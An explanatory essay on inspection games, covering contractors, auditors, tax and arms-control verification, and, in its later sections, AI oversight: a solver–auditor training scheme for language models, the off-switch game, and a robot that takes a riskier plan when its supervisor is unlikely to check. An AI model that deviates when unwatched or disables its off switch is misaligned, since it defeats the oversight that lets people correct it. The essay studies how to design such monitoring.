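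Reducing deviation requires changing the payoffs of whoever decides whether to check. If an inspection cost the owner 1 instead of 2, the contractor would deviate on 2.5% of houses and her payoff would rise to 8.75. The same formula applies to the property company that left the decision to an employee. The employee loses only 4 from bad wiring, so in equilibrium the contractor deviates on 2/4, or half, of his jobs, and the company would do better not to hire him. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats*, find that a higher punishment can even undermine deterrence, because it lowers the maximum intensity of monitoring that is possible when the monitoring is delegated.

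The paradox holds only when the penalty makes no difference to the person checking, as when a licensing board fines the contractor and keeps the money. If he instead had to pay the owner compensation worth 12 to her, she would gain more from catching him, and he would deviate on 2/52, or 3.8%, of houses. Raising the compensation to 27 would reduce that share to 3.0%.

Munich's transport operator keeps its fines too. In Avenhaus's equilibrium, the share of passengers who don't pay equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, so doubling the fine halves both fare-dodging and checking. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) likewise conclude that Tsebelis's result holds only in some cases.

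The model also assumes a single encounter. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), a published exchange about the original article, Bianco objects that the players meet repeatedly, so the game should be iterated. An owner who expects to hire the same contractor for years may keep checking after he has started to comply, because she knows he will stop complying if she stops checking.

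Tsebelis's own evidence was indirect. A 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences had found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime, and Tsebelis took this as a sign that the game was the better model. This is weak support, because legislators often raise penalties in response to rising crime, which can hide a real deterrent effect, and because a study with poor data can miss an effect that exists.

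### Laboratory tests

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the paradox with 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Half of them could steal from one another and half were inspectors. In each of 30 rounds, the computer formed groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors and gave each inspector one person to watch. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector lost 5 points for inspecting and gained 10 if the inspection uncovered a theft.

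A thief caught by the inspector lost 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. The penalty went up after 15 rounds in the first experiment and down in the second. In equilibrium, half of the potential thieves should steal under either penalty, while the inspection rate should be 83% under the low penalty and 20% under the high one. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the rounds.

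| | Predicted | First experiment (penalty rises) | Second experiment (penalty falls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Theft, low penalty** | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| **Theft, high penalty** | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| **Inspection, low penalty** | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| **Inspection, high penalty** | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

The inspectors checked less when the penalty was higher, but the drop was far smaller than the 63 points the theory predicts. The potential thieves, who according to the theory should not have reacted, stole roughly 20 points less often, a stronger response than the inspectors'.

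Neither side chose the best response to the other's behaviour. In the first experiment, inspectors checked about half the time under the low penalty, so stealing earned 5 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 points on average and everyone should have stolen. Under the high penalty, they checked about 35% of the time, so stealing lost almost 4 points on average, yet well over a third of people still stole.

Rauhut and Junker reproduced this pattern in a simulation. When simulated players remembered every round and chose whatever paid best against the average behavior so far, their rates of theft and inspection swung widely but averaged close to the predicted ones. When the researchers made each decision partly random, penalties began to reduce theft and had less effect on inspections. The simulation matched the real players best when random noise made up about half the weight in each decision. Rauhut and Junker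 conclude that punishment deters because people are not fully rational, which reverses the usual view. They chose the amount of noise to match the data, so a good fit shows that this explanation is possible but doesn't rule out others, such as a reluctance to steal.

Thirty rounds may also have been too few for both sides to finish adjusting, and the paradox describes what happens after they have. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, found that people learn slowly in inspection situations. A contractor who builds one house a year may not finish adjusting within a career.

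The theory also predicts that paying inspectors more for catching thieves should reduce theft without increasing inspections. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) tested this with 200 people. Theft fell as predicted, but inspections increased. In both designs, people responded to their own incentives as well as the other side's, whereas in equilibrium they would respond only to the other side's.

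Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, studied what potential offenders believe about checks. They put 675 people into groups of three and gave each group 1,500 points meant for a charity. One member could take the points. That person knew the penalty, which ranged from 100 to 1,900 points, but not the chance of detection, which another member had set between 25% and 85%. At the lowest penalty, taking the points had a positive expected payoff at every available detection rate. At the highest penalty, the expected payoff was positive only if the chance of detection was below 44%.

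When a group member had chosen the penalty, higher penalties came with more detection, the opposite of the trade-off in the inspection game. When the computer had drawn the penalty at random, detection was unrelated to the penalty. Potential offenders expected, on average, about the same chance of detection at every penalty, with 34% expecting more detection at higher penalties and 33% expecting less. They took the points less often when the penalty was higher.

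The finding about detection rests on few cases, since only four of the 151 groups that chose a penalty picked the highest one. The enforcers also earned nothing by catching anyone, so they had no financial reason to check, whereas the owner has 40 at stake. The evidence on beliefs is more useful here. A higher penalty leaves deviation unchanged only if the agent realises that checks have become rarer. If he can see the penalty but not the checks, and doesn't infer that a higher penalty means fewer checks, Becker's prediction may hold for a long time.

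### A model that answers and a model that audits

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same game to two language models trained together. A solver answers a question and an auditor decides whether to challenge the answer. The paper uses "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely, so the theory doesn't require either model to think about rewards.

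The solver gets an extra benefit Ω from a misaligned answer, such as a persuasive but wrong one. An audit gives it a reward r_A for an aligned answer and r_M for a misaligned one. The auditor earns r_catch for catching a misaligned answer, pays r_audit for every audit, and loses a further r_fp if it audits an aligned answer. In equilibrium,

chance of an aligned answer = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp)

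chance of an audit = Ω/(r_A − r_M)

These formulas apply exactly to the owner and contractor. The owner's r_catch is 40, r_audit is 2 and r_fp is 0, so the first formula gives 38/40 = 0.95. The contractor's Ω is 3, and an inspection makes a difference of 15 to him, so the second gives 3/15 = 0.2.

A designer can place this equilibrium anywhere by choosing the rewards, but training may not reach it. Agarwal and colleagues point out that it is generally not a stable attractor, so two models that adjust to each other won't necessarily settle there. The designer would most like aligned answers with no audits, but that outcome isn't an equilibrium. Because models change gradually during training, the researchers try to hold them near that outcome by changing the rewards whenever the models start to drift.

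In the experiment, the solver was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that either wrote a Python program or declined to answer. The auditor either wrote a test meant to expose a bug or let the program pass. After each of 80 training rounds, a controller scored the results and picked one of eight reward schemes for the next round, favouring those that had worked well but still trying the others. It gave the highest scores to correct programs and the lowest to bugs that the auditor missed.

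The researchers counted a wrong program as a hallucination and measured hallucinations as a share of all responses, including refusals.

| Training method | Hallucination rate at the end |
|---|---|
| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed rewards, default scheme | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards, right or wrong only | 60.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

The reported 52% cut compares 28.6% with 59.8%, the best result from the other three methods. The rate before training was 61.9%, so those methods barely improved it. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming tasks, the solver trained with changing rewards hallucinated on 56.75% of 400 tasks, compared with 84% for the solver trained with fixed right-or-wrong rewards.

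Some of this improvement came from declining more tasks. On LiveCodeBench, the solver with changing rewards was right more often when it answered than the solver with the right-or-wrong scheme, but it solved fewer tasks overall. It declined so many that it scored below the original model on the researchers' own scale of values.

Agarwal and colleagues ran each method only once, so chance variation in training could explain part of the gap. The results also don't test the equilibrium formulas, because better rewards could reduce hallucinations even if the models never behaved as the game predicts. But they suggest that a fixed reward scheme can leave a pair of models stuck in bad behavior.

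### Advice, prediction or description

Avenhaus uses the equilibrium to advise a transport operator on how many passengers to check. Such advice is odd for the owner, because if the contractor deviates 5% of the time, she gets 7.5 however often she checks. She has reason to check one house in five only because of how that rate affects him, and it affects him only if he expects it. If she could commit to a rate and let him see it, she would be playing a different game.

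The advice is also sensitive to errors in the owner's estimate of the contractor's payoffs. In a penalty kick, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the right random mix limits how badly a player can do, but the owner's mix doesn't protect her in this way. If the contractor's gain from thin cable is 4, not the 3 she assumed, he expects 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 12 = 0.8 from using it and does so every time. Her payoff is then −32.4 per house. Checking 30% of houses would cost her only 0.2 more per house in fees and would deter a contractor who gains up to about 5, provided he knew the rate. An owner who isn't sure of the contractor's payoffs should check more often than the formula recommends.

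The equilibrium has predicted individual behavior poorly in the laboratory. It is hard to see why it would do better elsewhere, since a contractor who expects a payoff of 0 from either choice has no reason to deviate on exactly one house in twenty.

Tsebelis offers a more plausible reading, in which the probabilities describe a population and nobody has to randomise. Contractors differ somewhat in what they gain from thin cable, and owners in what they pay for inspections, so 5% of contractors might always use thin cable and 20% of owners might always inspect. Tsebelis argues that the players needn't be sophisticated either, because people who switch to whichever choice has been giving better results would also end up at these rates.

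That last claim is too strong if it means that the rates stay constant. Rauhut and Junker's simulated learners kept overshooting, and Agarwal and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. The 5% may only be an average over years in which hardly anyone deviates and years in which many do. An owner who sampled recent jobs in a year with few deviations would conclude that inspections were a waste of money.

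A population may also include contractors who would never cheat. Suppose, as in Sato's model, that 90% are honest and 10% greedy, and that the owner can't tell them apart. The overall rate of deviation is still 5%, so the greedy ones deviate half the time. But if only 3% are greedy, they can all deviate on every job and checking still isn't worthwhile for the owner. She trusts everyone and gets 8.5 per house. Raising the penalty from 12 to 27, or even to 2,700, would then change nothing, because she never sends an inspector.

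## Announcing random checks in advance

Suppose the owner tells the contractor, before he starts, that she will check a random 21% of her houses. If he believes her, he expects 0.79 × 3 − 0.21 × 12 = −0.15 from deviating and 0 from complying, so he follows the plan in every house. Her payoff is 10 per house minus the fees for the houses she checks.

| Announced rate | Contractor's best choice | Owner's payoff per house |
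|---|---|---|
| 0% | Deviate | −40 |
| 10% | Deviate | −36.2 |
| 19% | Deviate | −32.8 |
| 21% | Comply | 9.58 |
| 30% | Comply | 9.4 |
| 100% | Comply | 8 |

Her payoff approaches 9.6 as the rate falls towards 20%. In the equilibrium without an announcement, she also checks 20% of houses but gets only 7.5.

The difference of 2.1 comes entirely from the contractor's behaviour. At a 20% checking rate, a deviation lowers the owner's average payoff by 42, from 9.6 to −32.4, and in the earlier equilibrium he deviated on 5% of houses. Those deviations were her only reason to keep checking. If she commits to a checking rate in advance, she keeps checking even when he never deviates, so he can comply every time.

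Announcing a rate also helps when few contractors are greedy. If only 3% are, trusting everyone gives her 8.5 per house, while announcing a rate just above 20% gives her almost 9.6. She does better by announcing as long as more than about 0.8% are greedy.

### Who gets to announce

The idea comes from work on arms control. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) considers a player who has promised to perform a duty and an inspector who may occasionally check that he does. The inspector can announce his mixed strategy in advance, but the other player can't openly threaten to break his promise. Similarly, a contractor who has signed the owner's plan can hardly tell her that he will use thin cable in one house out of twenty.

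Game theorists use the term "inspector leadership" for announcing random checks in advance. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys its development alongside applications to arms control, auditing and environmental surveillance. The practice is also common. According to *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992), the inspected party in various international safeguards systems is told what procedure the inspectors will follow.

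At exactly 20%, the contractor is indifferent between complying and not complying. Maschler assumed that he would then do what suits the inspector. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, justifies this without relying on goodwill. If the contractor didn't comply at 20%, the owner could make him comply by announcing a slightly higher rate, so 20% can be her best announcement only if he complies at that rate.

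In practice she should again leave a margin for error, since an extra percentage point of checking costs her only 0.02 per house. People also don't all switch at the threshold. Rauhut and Junker's potential thieves didn't, although nobody had told them the inspection rate.

### A few inspections spread over time

So far the owner could always pay for another inspection. Suppose instead that she is building five houses one after another and can afford only one inspection. The contractor sees when the inspector comes, so he knows once she has used it.

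Von Stengel's paper extends a 1962 model of this problem by Dresher. As with the schedules for computer agents, the solution works backward from the last house. If one house is left and she still has her inspection, she uses it. If n houses are left, with n greater than 1, she inspects the next one with probability 1/(n + F/B), where F/B is the contractor's penalty divided by his gain, which is 4 here. She therefore inspects the first house with probability 1/9. If the inspection is still unused, the probability is 1/8, 1/7 and 1/6 for the next three houses and 1 for the last. Overall, each of the first four houses has a 1/9 chance of inspection and the last has a 5/9 chance.

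She usually saves the inspection for the end because it deters him only until she uses it. If she commits to this schedule, he complies until the inspector has come and then uses thin cable in every remaining house, which makes an average of about 1.1 bad houses out of five. Compared with sound wiring, she loses 50 from an unnoticed fault and 10 from stopping a faulty job, so by von Stengel's formulas her expected loss is about 56 if she commits to the schedule and 104 if she doesn't, although the inspection probabilities are the same in both cases.

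The owner wouldn't know how often the contractor has already cheated, but the schedule doesn't depend on that number. Von Stengel proves that this independence requires the penalty for each violation to be proportional to the gain from it.

A separate 20% draw for each house would also use one inspection on average, but it would deter him in all five houses because he could never be sure the inspections were over. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could specify such a frequency instead of a fixed number of visits, with a public randomising device. The drawback is that the owner's bill would vary, and about a quarter of the time it would cover two or more inspections.

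Deterrence over time may not need precise probabilities. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) analyse a facility that gets one inspection on one of three possible dates, followed by a final inspection that catches any violation. The operator gains more the longer a violation goes undetected. If the inspectors choose the three dates with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, a violation lasts at most 11/6 periods on average, whenever it starts. A penalty worth more than 11/6 periods of gain therefore deters the operator. With such a penalty, many other probabilities also work, and the inspectors can use these ones without knowing the operator's exact payoffs.

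### When compliant people fail the check

If the inspector catches a share d of deviations and never flags sound work, the contractor complies when

q > B/(d(B + F))

In the example, the required checking rate is 0.2/d, so no rate is enough if d is 0.2 or less. With the inspector who catches 54% of faults, the owner gets almost 9.3 per house, compared with 5.4 in the equilibrium without commitment.

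False alarms make deterrence harder because they reduce the benefit of complying. Suppose the inspector flags a share f of sound jobs and the contractor pays the same penalty whether or not the flag is correct. Complying then gives him −qfF, and he complies when

q > B/(d(B + F) − fF)

With d = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the required rate rises from 22.2% to 23.3%. Out of 1,000 houses, the inspector visits about 233 and flags about 12. All 12 contractors did sound work, because the threat of inspection has deterred bad work. The owner can figure this out, so she knows each flag is false. But if she ignores flags for that reason, the threat no longer deters anyone.

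The friend who notices 30% of faults and objects to 20% of sound jobs can't deter the contractor, no matter how often he checks. If he never objected to sound work, he could deter the contractor by checking just over two houses in three.

Avenhaus and Okada include the same effect in their condition for legal behaviour, along with the harm a false alarm does to the inspector. In medical or biological research, statisticians set the false alarm rate by convention. Avenhaus and Krieger argue that this is unsuitable for international safeguards, where a false accusation has serious consequences for both sides. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on verification, also notes that both players want to avoid false alarms.

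### Penalties and bonds

In the game without commitment, a heavier penalty led the owner to check less but left her no better off. When she announces the rate in advance, she benefits from checking less. If the penalty rises from 12 to 27, she can announce a rate of just over 10% instead of 20%, and her payoff rises from about 9.6 to 9.8.

If she can't impose a heavier penalty, she can ask the contractor for a bond, a deposit that he forfeits if he fails an inspection. A bond of 15 has the same effect as raising the penalty to 27. An inspector who catches only 15% of faults can't deter the contractor with the original penalty alone, but can with the bond if he checks just over two houses in three.

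A bonus of 15 for passing an inspection would also halve the required rate. It would cost her 1.5 per house on average and save only 0.2 in fees, so she would have to lower the contractor's basic pay to offset the difference. He would then give up money at the start and get it back after passing an inspection, much as with a bond.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, prove a more general version of this result. In their model, higher penalties and cheaper audits never hurt an auditor who commits to a policy, and can help. Their two real examples are from China and Virginia. China fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover, so at the top rate a detection chance above 10% should be enough to deter them. Virginia charges drivers who evade a toll the toll itself plus a fee of up to $100. At the maximum fee, catching about one evader in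 26 would deter someone from skipping a $4 toll.

The owner gains little from ever larger penalties, since she was spending only 0.4 per house on checks. A bond of 135 would save her 0.36 of that, but few contractors could afford to post it. Tax models often limit penalties in a similar way. In Yim (2009), *Efficient Committed Budget for Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees*, the fine can't exceed the income a taxpayer has left after paying the tax.

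Large penalties also expose honest contractors to rare but severe losses. With a bond of 135 and the inspector who wrongly flags one sound job in twenty, a compliant contractor has about one chance in 850 per house of losing 147. His average loss from false alarms rises only slightly, from 0.14 to 0.17, but a cautious person would demand extra pay for the risk of such a large loss or refuse the job. If the owner holds the bond, she has a strong reason to invent a fault, so a third party should hold it.

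### Checking only some reports

Sometimes the supervisor can use the agent's own report to decide when to check. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers a firm that raises money for a project whose return only the firm can see. An investor can learn the return through an audit, which uses resources. Before the project starts, the firm and the investor agree on when an audit will happen and what the firm will pay in each case.

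Without an audit, the firm's payment can't depend on the return, because the firm would always report whichever return led to the smallest payment. The contract therefore sets a fixed payment for all unaudited cases. The firm will request an audit only if its payment after the audit, plus the audit cost, is less than the fixed payment.

Townsend shows that the best contract of this kind requires audits only when returns are low. This resembles ordinary debt, in which the borrower pays a fixed sum and nobody examines its accounts unless it defaults. It also resembles insurance with a deductible, where the insurer investigates only losses large enough to claim for.

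Townsend's basic model allows only fixed rules, under which each return is either always or never audited. Townsend then shows that random audits can make both sides better off and calls this "a major criticism of the deterministic scheme".

In the house example, suppose the contractor may charge an extra 5 if the old walls turn out to need more work, which the owner can't see without checking. She has no reason to check when he asks for nothing extra. Checking every claim would cost her 2 per claim. If she instead checks a random 30% of claims and a false one carries a penalty of 12 when caught, he expects 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 12 = −0.1 from lying, so he does better by being honest, and checking costs her an average of 0.6 per claim.

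This reasoning extends to taxes. Under very general conditions, the best policy for a tax authority is to audit some reports at random and to reward taxpayers whose audited reports prove true. But if random rules are even slightly harder to run than fixed ones, the extra effort may cancel out the gain, which could explain why lenders still use plain debt contracts.

Das and colleagues study a principal who receives reports from many people at once. One of their examples is the US Supplemental Security Income programme, which pays monthly benefits only to applicants who declare less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency announces how often it will audit each kind of report. The applicants then settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the agency, so the agency can't count on applicants to tell the truth when they would do equally well by lying.

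Under this assumption there may be no best policy. In one example, half of the applicants are entitled to 1 and half to 2, and anyone caught falsely claiming 2 loses 4. If the agency audits a quarter of the claims for 2, applicants entitled to 1 are indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and all of them lie. At any higher rate they all tell the truth. With the paper's figures, the agency's payoff per applicant jumps from 0.25 at a rate of a quarter to almost 1.875 just above it. From any higher rate, the agency can do slightly better by moving closer to a quarter without reaching it.

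The paper's main result is an efficient way to get as close to the best payoff as the agency likes. The method needs to compare only a small set of policies, in each of which everyone entitled to less than some cut-off makes the same false claim and everyone else is honest. The researchers also find that adjusting the audit rates after seeing the reports brings no advantage, as long as no single applicant can noticeably change the overall pattern of reports.

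### The temptation to stop

After announcing a rate, the owner is still tempted to stop checking once the contractor complies, because she could save 2 by quietly cancelling a visit. A contractor who expects her to do this won't believe the announcement, and the owner's payoff falls back to 7.5.

This is the most serious objection to inspector leadership, and many models assume it away. *Tight Samurai Accountant* (2025), for example, assumes that a contract can specify the probability of an audit. Von Stengel acknowledges that the inspector needs some power of commitment.

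One remedy is a public lottery, in which the contractor and the owner could roll a six-sided die together once he has finished the wiring. If only one number triggers an inspection, the rate is 16.7%, which is too low. If two numbers do, the rate is 33.3% and the owner's payoff is about 9.3. Rolling the die together lets the contractor see that the selection was fair, but the owner could still cancel the inspection afterwards. The contract would need to require the inspection before the plasterers start, or penalize her for skipping it.

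She could also pay for the inspections in advance, so that cancelling one saves nothing. Avenhaus and Krieger treat the number of inspections as fixed for a similar reason. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has a fixed inspection budget for specific facilities or states under international agreement.

A fixed budget is easiest to use when many jobs finish together. If the owner has a hundred houses ready at once, she can pay for exactly 20 inspections and choose the houses at random. Every contractor then faces a 20% chance of being inspected, and none can wait for the inspections to run out. If she instead gave each house a separate 20% chance, she would usually need between 12 and 28 inspections and would have to reserve money for more than 20.

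Yim studies this problem for a tax office that audits only suspicious returns and doesn't know in advance how many it will get. Under the proposed rule, the office audits a set share of them, up to a ceiling. Taxpayers can't see how many other returns look suspicious, so they respond to their average chance of an audit, and the office can keep that average on target with a smaller budget. But a legislature can take back money the office doesn't spend. The US Internal Revenue Service received $9,998 million for the 2005 fiscal year and lost $80.6 million of it, less than 1%, because it was unspent.

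Another remedy is to let somebody else decide. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, shows that a government can achieve the full benefit of commitment by handing its tax audits to a manager with a simple incentive scheme based on published totals. It can't do so by keeping control of the audits and committing itself directly to those totals. The owner could likewise let an inspector choose which houses to check, as long as his pay doesn't tempt him to skip them. He might still sign the form without looking, so she would also need planted faults or rechecks.

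An owner who builds many houses may keep her word to protect her reputation. Cancelling a visit saves her 2, but if contractors find out and stop believing her, she loses 2.1 on every later house. Sending the inspector is therefore worthwhile if she plans several more houses and contractors notice cancellations quickly. They may not notice quickly, because even if she keeps to a 20% rate, five houses in a row will go unchecked about a third of the time.

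### Doubts about the inspector's capacity

A run of unchecked houses can also make the agent doubt an owner who is keeping her word. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector can carry out audits regularly. A functioning inspector can raise the chance of an audit with more effort, while a constrained one always audits at a lower rate. Each period without an audit makes the firm more likely to think the inspector is constrained. After enough such periods, the firm violates the rules even if the inspector is functioning and trying as hard as possible.

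In a simplified version of the house example, this could happen after only five houses. Suppose a functioning inspector visits 25% of houses and an overstretched one visits 5%, and the contractor thinks there is a 10% chance that his inspector is overstretched. He expects a visit to 23% of houses, which is enough to deter him. After five houses without a visit, he raises the chance that the inspector is overstretched to about 27%. The rate he expects drops just below 20%, and he deviates. Even a functioning inspector has about a 24% chance of visiting none of the first five houses.

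This calculation leaves out future payoffs, which matter in Lukyanov's model because a detected violation ends the relationship. A patient firm may therefore keep complying much longer. Lukyanov proves that, under the model's conditions, some finite run of missed audits is enough to make the firm violate. But the run length guaranteed to be enough can be very large, and the proof doesn't show how often firms reach that point.

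An inspection that finds no faults can still restore deterrence. In the house example, one inspection offsets almost seven missed ones in the contractor's estimate of the inspector. The owner should therefore tell contractors about every inspection, not only those that found faults, because when the wiring is sound, a list of detected faults would be empty whether or not anyone was inspecting.

Raising the minimum rate also helps in this example. If an overstretched inspector could still visit 15% of houses, and a functioning one visited about 24% so that the average stayed at 23%, it would take 18 missed visits to reach the same point. Lukyanov finds that a higher minimum keeps expected enforcement higher during a run of missed audits, but doesn't prove that it always delays violations.

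Doubts about capacity are often justified. The Smart Prosperity Institute reports that many environmental agencies lack the money for the audits they need, and that budget cuts are making this worse. An agency that can check only 11% of sites would do better to announce 11% than 21%, and to seek a penalty large enough to make the lower rate a deterrent. In the house example, that means raising the penalty from 12 to 27.

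## A worked case of supervising a robot's delivery plan

A robot has to bring an office employee a coffee from the kitchen and a parcel from reception. It can deliver the coffee first and then go back down a long corridor for the parcel, or it can carry both on one tray, which saves a trip but might spill coffee on a parcel that isn't waterproof. Some supervisors would accept the shared tray and others would object. *Inference of Human's Observation Strategy for Monitoring Robot's Behavior* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2019) used this task to work out how often a supervisor must check a robot that would rather make one trip. The journal version is *A Game-Theoretic Model of Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2025).

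The supervisor can read the robot's plan before it sets off, watch the robot carry it out, or do neither. Unlike the owner of the house, who had only one kind of inspection available, she has two that take different amounts of effort, so she has to decide which to use as well as how often.

### What the model assumes

The supervisor has her own view of what is safe and can stop the robot whenever she sees it breaking her rules. Watching the robot takes effort, and so does stopping it, because she then has to make sure it completes the delivery safely. The worst outcome for her is an unsafe delivery that she didn't see, since she takes the blame when it is discovered.

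The robot doesn't know which supervisor it has, but it knows what each possible supervisor would object to. It can therefore make a safe plan that all of them would accept, or one it prefers that only some would accept. It picks the second if it can do so without being caught. Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to the other people a robot may have to serve, rather than to laziness. For example, a shared car's supervisor may want the shortest route while its passenger wants to avoid hills.

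They also assume that the robot never shows the supervisor one plan and then carries out another, and that it can't switch plans once it has started. She therefore learns everything from reading the plan that she would learn from watching the robot.

### A robot that wants only what its supervisor wants

Zahedi and colleagues contrast their robot with the one in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). That robot's only goal is to do what is good for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. It can take its planned action at once, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

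Let U be the value of the action to the human, with switching off worth 0. A rational human allows the action only if U is positive. The robot's incentive to wait, compared with the better of its other two options, is then

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

E means the average over the robot's beliefs about U. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same reasoning is behind the theorem that free information never hurts on average.

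Suppose the contractor in the house example wanted only what the owner wanted and was 90% sure of his work. His incentive to wait for her verdict would be 4, the same as the value to her of a perfect inspection before the fee, so he would ask for the inspection himself.

The contractor's willingness to wait for the owner's approval depends on how good her judgement is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. If the contractor were 90% sure of his work, and the owner always stopped bad work but also stopped more than 44% of good work, he would serve her better by going ahead without asking. If he were 99% sure, that threshold would fall to about 4%.

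A confident robot is therefore hard to correct, but a robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants is less useful, so a designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this trade-off gets worse when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also note that their robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn about U from that source, and then decide for itself.

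Later papers vary what each side knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), each side may see things the other can't, and giving the human more information can make the AI defer to her less. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives the AI private knowledge about how good its own proposal is.

None of these changes gives the robot a reason to want something its supervisor doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their human and robot have no "inherent" misalignment. Zahedi and colleagues object that this assumption fails when a company rents the robot out, or when the robot has several supervisors to satisfy. In the coffee example, the supervisor has to check because the robot also counts its own interests. If it counted only hers, it would make two trips without any checks, because the extra trip doesn't affect her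 if she isn't watching and the shared tray might leave her much worse off.

### The coffee-and-parcel payoffs

Zahedi and colleagues ran a planning program on the task. It calculated a cost of 14 for carrying out the safe plan and 10 for the lower-cost plan. They added 3.80 and 3.54, respectively, for the time the robot takes to make each plan, so the robot's total cost is 17.80 for the safe plan and 13.54 for the lower-cost one.

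If a supervisor rejects the cheap plan before the robot sets out, the robot saves the 10 it would have spent carrying it out but incurs a penalty of 20 for not making the delivery. If she stops the robot on the way, it has also spent 3 on moving.

Reading the safe plan costs the supervisor 0.95, and watching the whole safe delivery costs her 8. An unsafe delivery that she didn't see costs her 20. The payoffs for a supervisor who objects to the shared tray are:

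| | Reads the plan | Watches the delivery | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cheap plan** | robot −23.54, supervisor −1.835 | robot −26.54, supervisor −9.5 | robot −13.54, supervisor −20 |
| **Safe plan** | robot −17.80, supervisor −0.95 | robot −17.80, supervisor −8 | robot −17.80, supervisor 0 |

A supervisor who accepts the shared tray never stops the robot, so the robot always loses 13.54 on the cheap plan. She loses 0.885 if she reads that plan, 4 if she watches the robot carry it out, and nothing if she does neither.

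With an objecting supervisor, no pair of fixed choices is stable, just as with the owner and the contractor.

### The trust boundary

Suppose the supervisor commits to looking at random. Let qN be the chance that she does neither, and qE the chance that she watches the delivery. She reads the plan the rest of the time, with probability 1 − qE − qN. The robot's expected payoff from the cheap plan is

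−23.54(1 − qE − qN) − 26.54qE − 13.54qN = −23.54 − 3qE + 10qN

The safe plan always gives it −17.80. It therefore prefers the safe plan when

10qN − 3qE − 5.74 < 0

Zahedi and colleagues call the line where the left side equals zero the trust boundary. The robot always follows the safe plan on one side of this boundary and the cheap plan on the other.

If the supervisor only reads plans, qE is 0 and qN must be below 0.574, so she has to read at least 42.6% of them. The formula for the contractor gives the same answer, because the robot gains 4.26 from an unnoticed deviation and loses 5.74 if she catches it in the plan, and 4.26/(4.26 + 5.74) is 0.426. If she only watches deliveries, the robot loses 8.74 when caught, and she has to watch 4.26/13, or about 33%, of them.

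Watching a delivery deters the robot more than reading a plan does, but it costs her over eight times as much. If she starts by only reading plans, each delivery she watches lets her skip reading 1.3 plans. Skipping them saves her about 1.2, but watching the delivery costs her 8. Reading alone is therefore the cheapest way to keep the robot to the safe plan.

The table shows an objecting supervisor's average loss per delivery under each policy, calculated from these payoffs. The losses for the two random policies are calculated at exactly the boundary rate of looking, so in practice she would have to look slightly more often.

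| Supervisor's policy | Robot's choice | Her average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never look | Cheap plan | 20 |
| Always watch | Safe plan | 8 |
| Watch 33% of deliveries | Safe plan | 2.6 |
| Always read | Safe plan | 0.95 |
| Read 43% of plans | Safe plan | 0.40 |

Zahedi and colleagues compare their boundary with earlier research on robots whose behaviour is easy for people to understand, which they say assumed that someone was always observing. Compared with constant observation, the supervisor's cost falls a lot, but most of the reduction comes from reading plans instead of watching deliveries, which lowers it from 8 to 0.95. Reading plans at random lowers it by a further 0.55.

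Reading would keep its advantage even if the estimate of the effort it takes were fairly far off. Zahedi and colleagues set that effort in proportion to the time the computer took to make the plan, which is a crude guide to how long a person needs to judge it. But the effort of reading would have to be more than 6, over six times their figure, before watching became the deterrent that took less effort.

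This conclusion is less likely to hold if the robot is dishonest. If the robot could show her the two-trip plan and then load both items on one tray, she would catch nothing by reading the plan and would have to watch the robot.

### If the supervisor cannot commit

If the supervisor can't commit to a reading rate, the inspection game applies again. Let y be the chance that the robot takes the cheap plan. An objecting supervisor's expected loss is 0.95(1 − y) + 1.835y if she reads the plan and 20y if she doesn't. These are equal when y is 0.95/19.115, or about 5%. She still reads 42.6% of plans, because that rate leaves the robot indifferent, but her average loss is now 0.99 instead of 0.40, which is slightly worse than if she could commit to reading every plan.

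Zahedi and colleagues reject this equilibrium for a different reason. A robot that sometimes takes the risky plan can't guarantee safety, and they don't think a supervisor should have to accept that. This is a fair reason to want a commitment from her, but they don't explain how the robot learns her rate, or what keeps her reading the plans once every plan she sees is safe.

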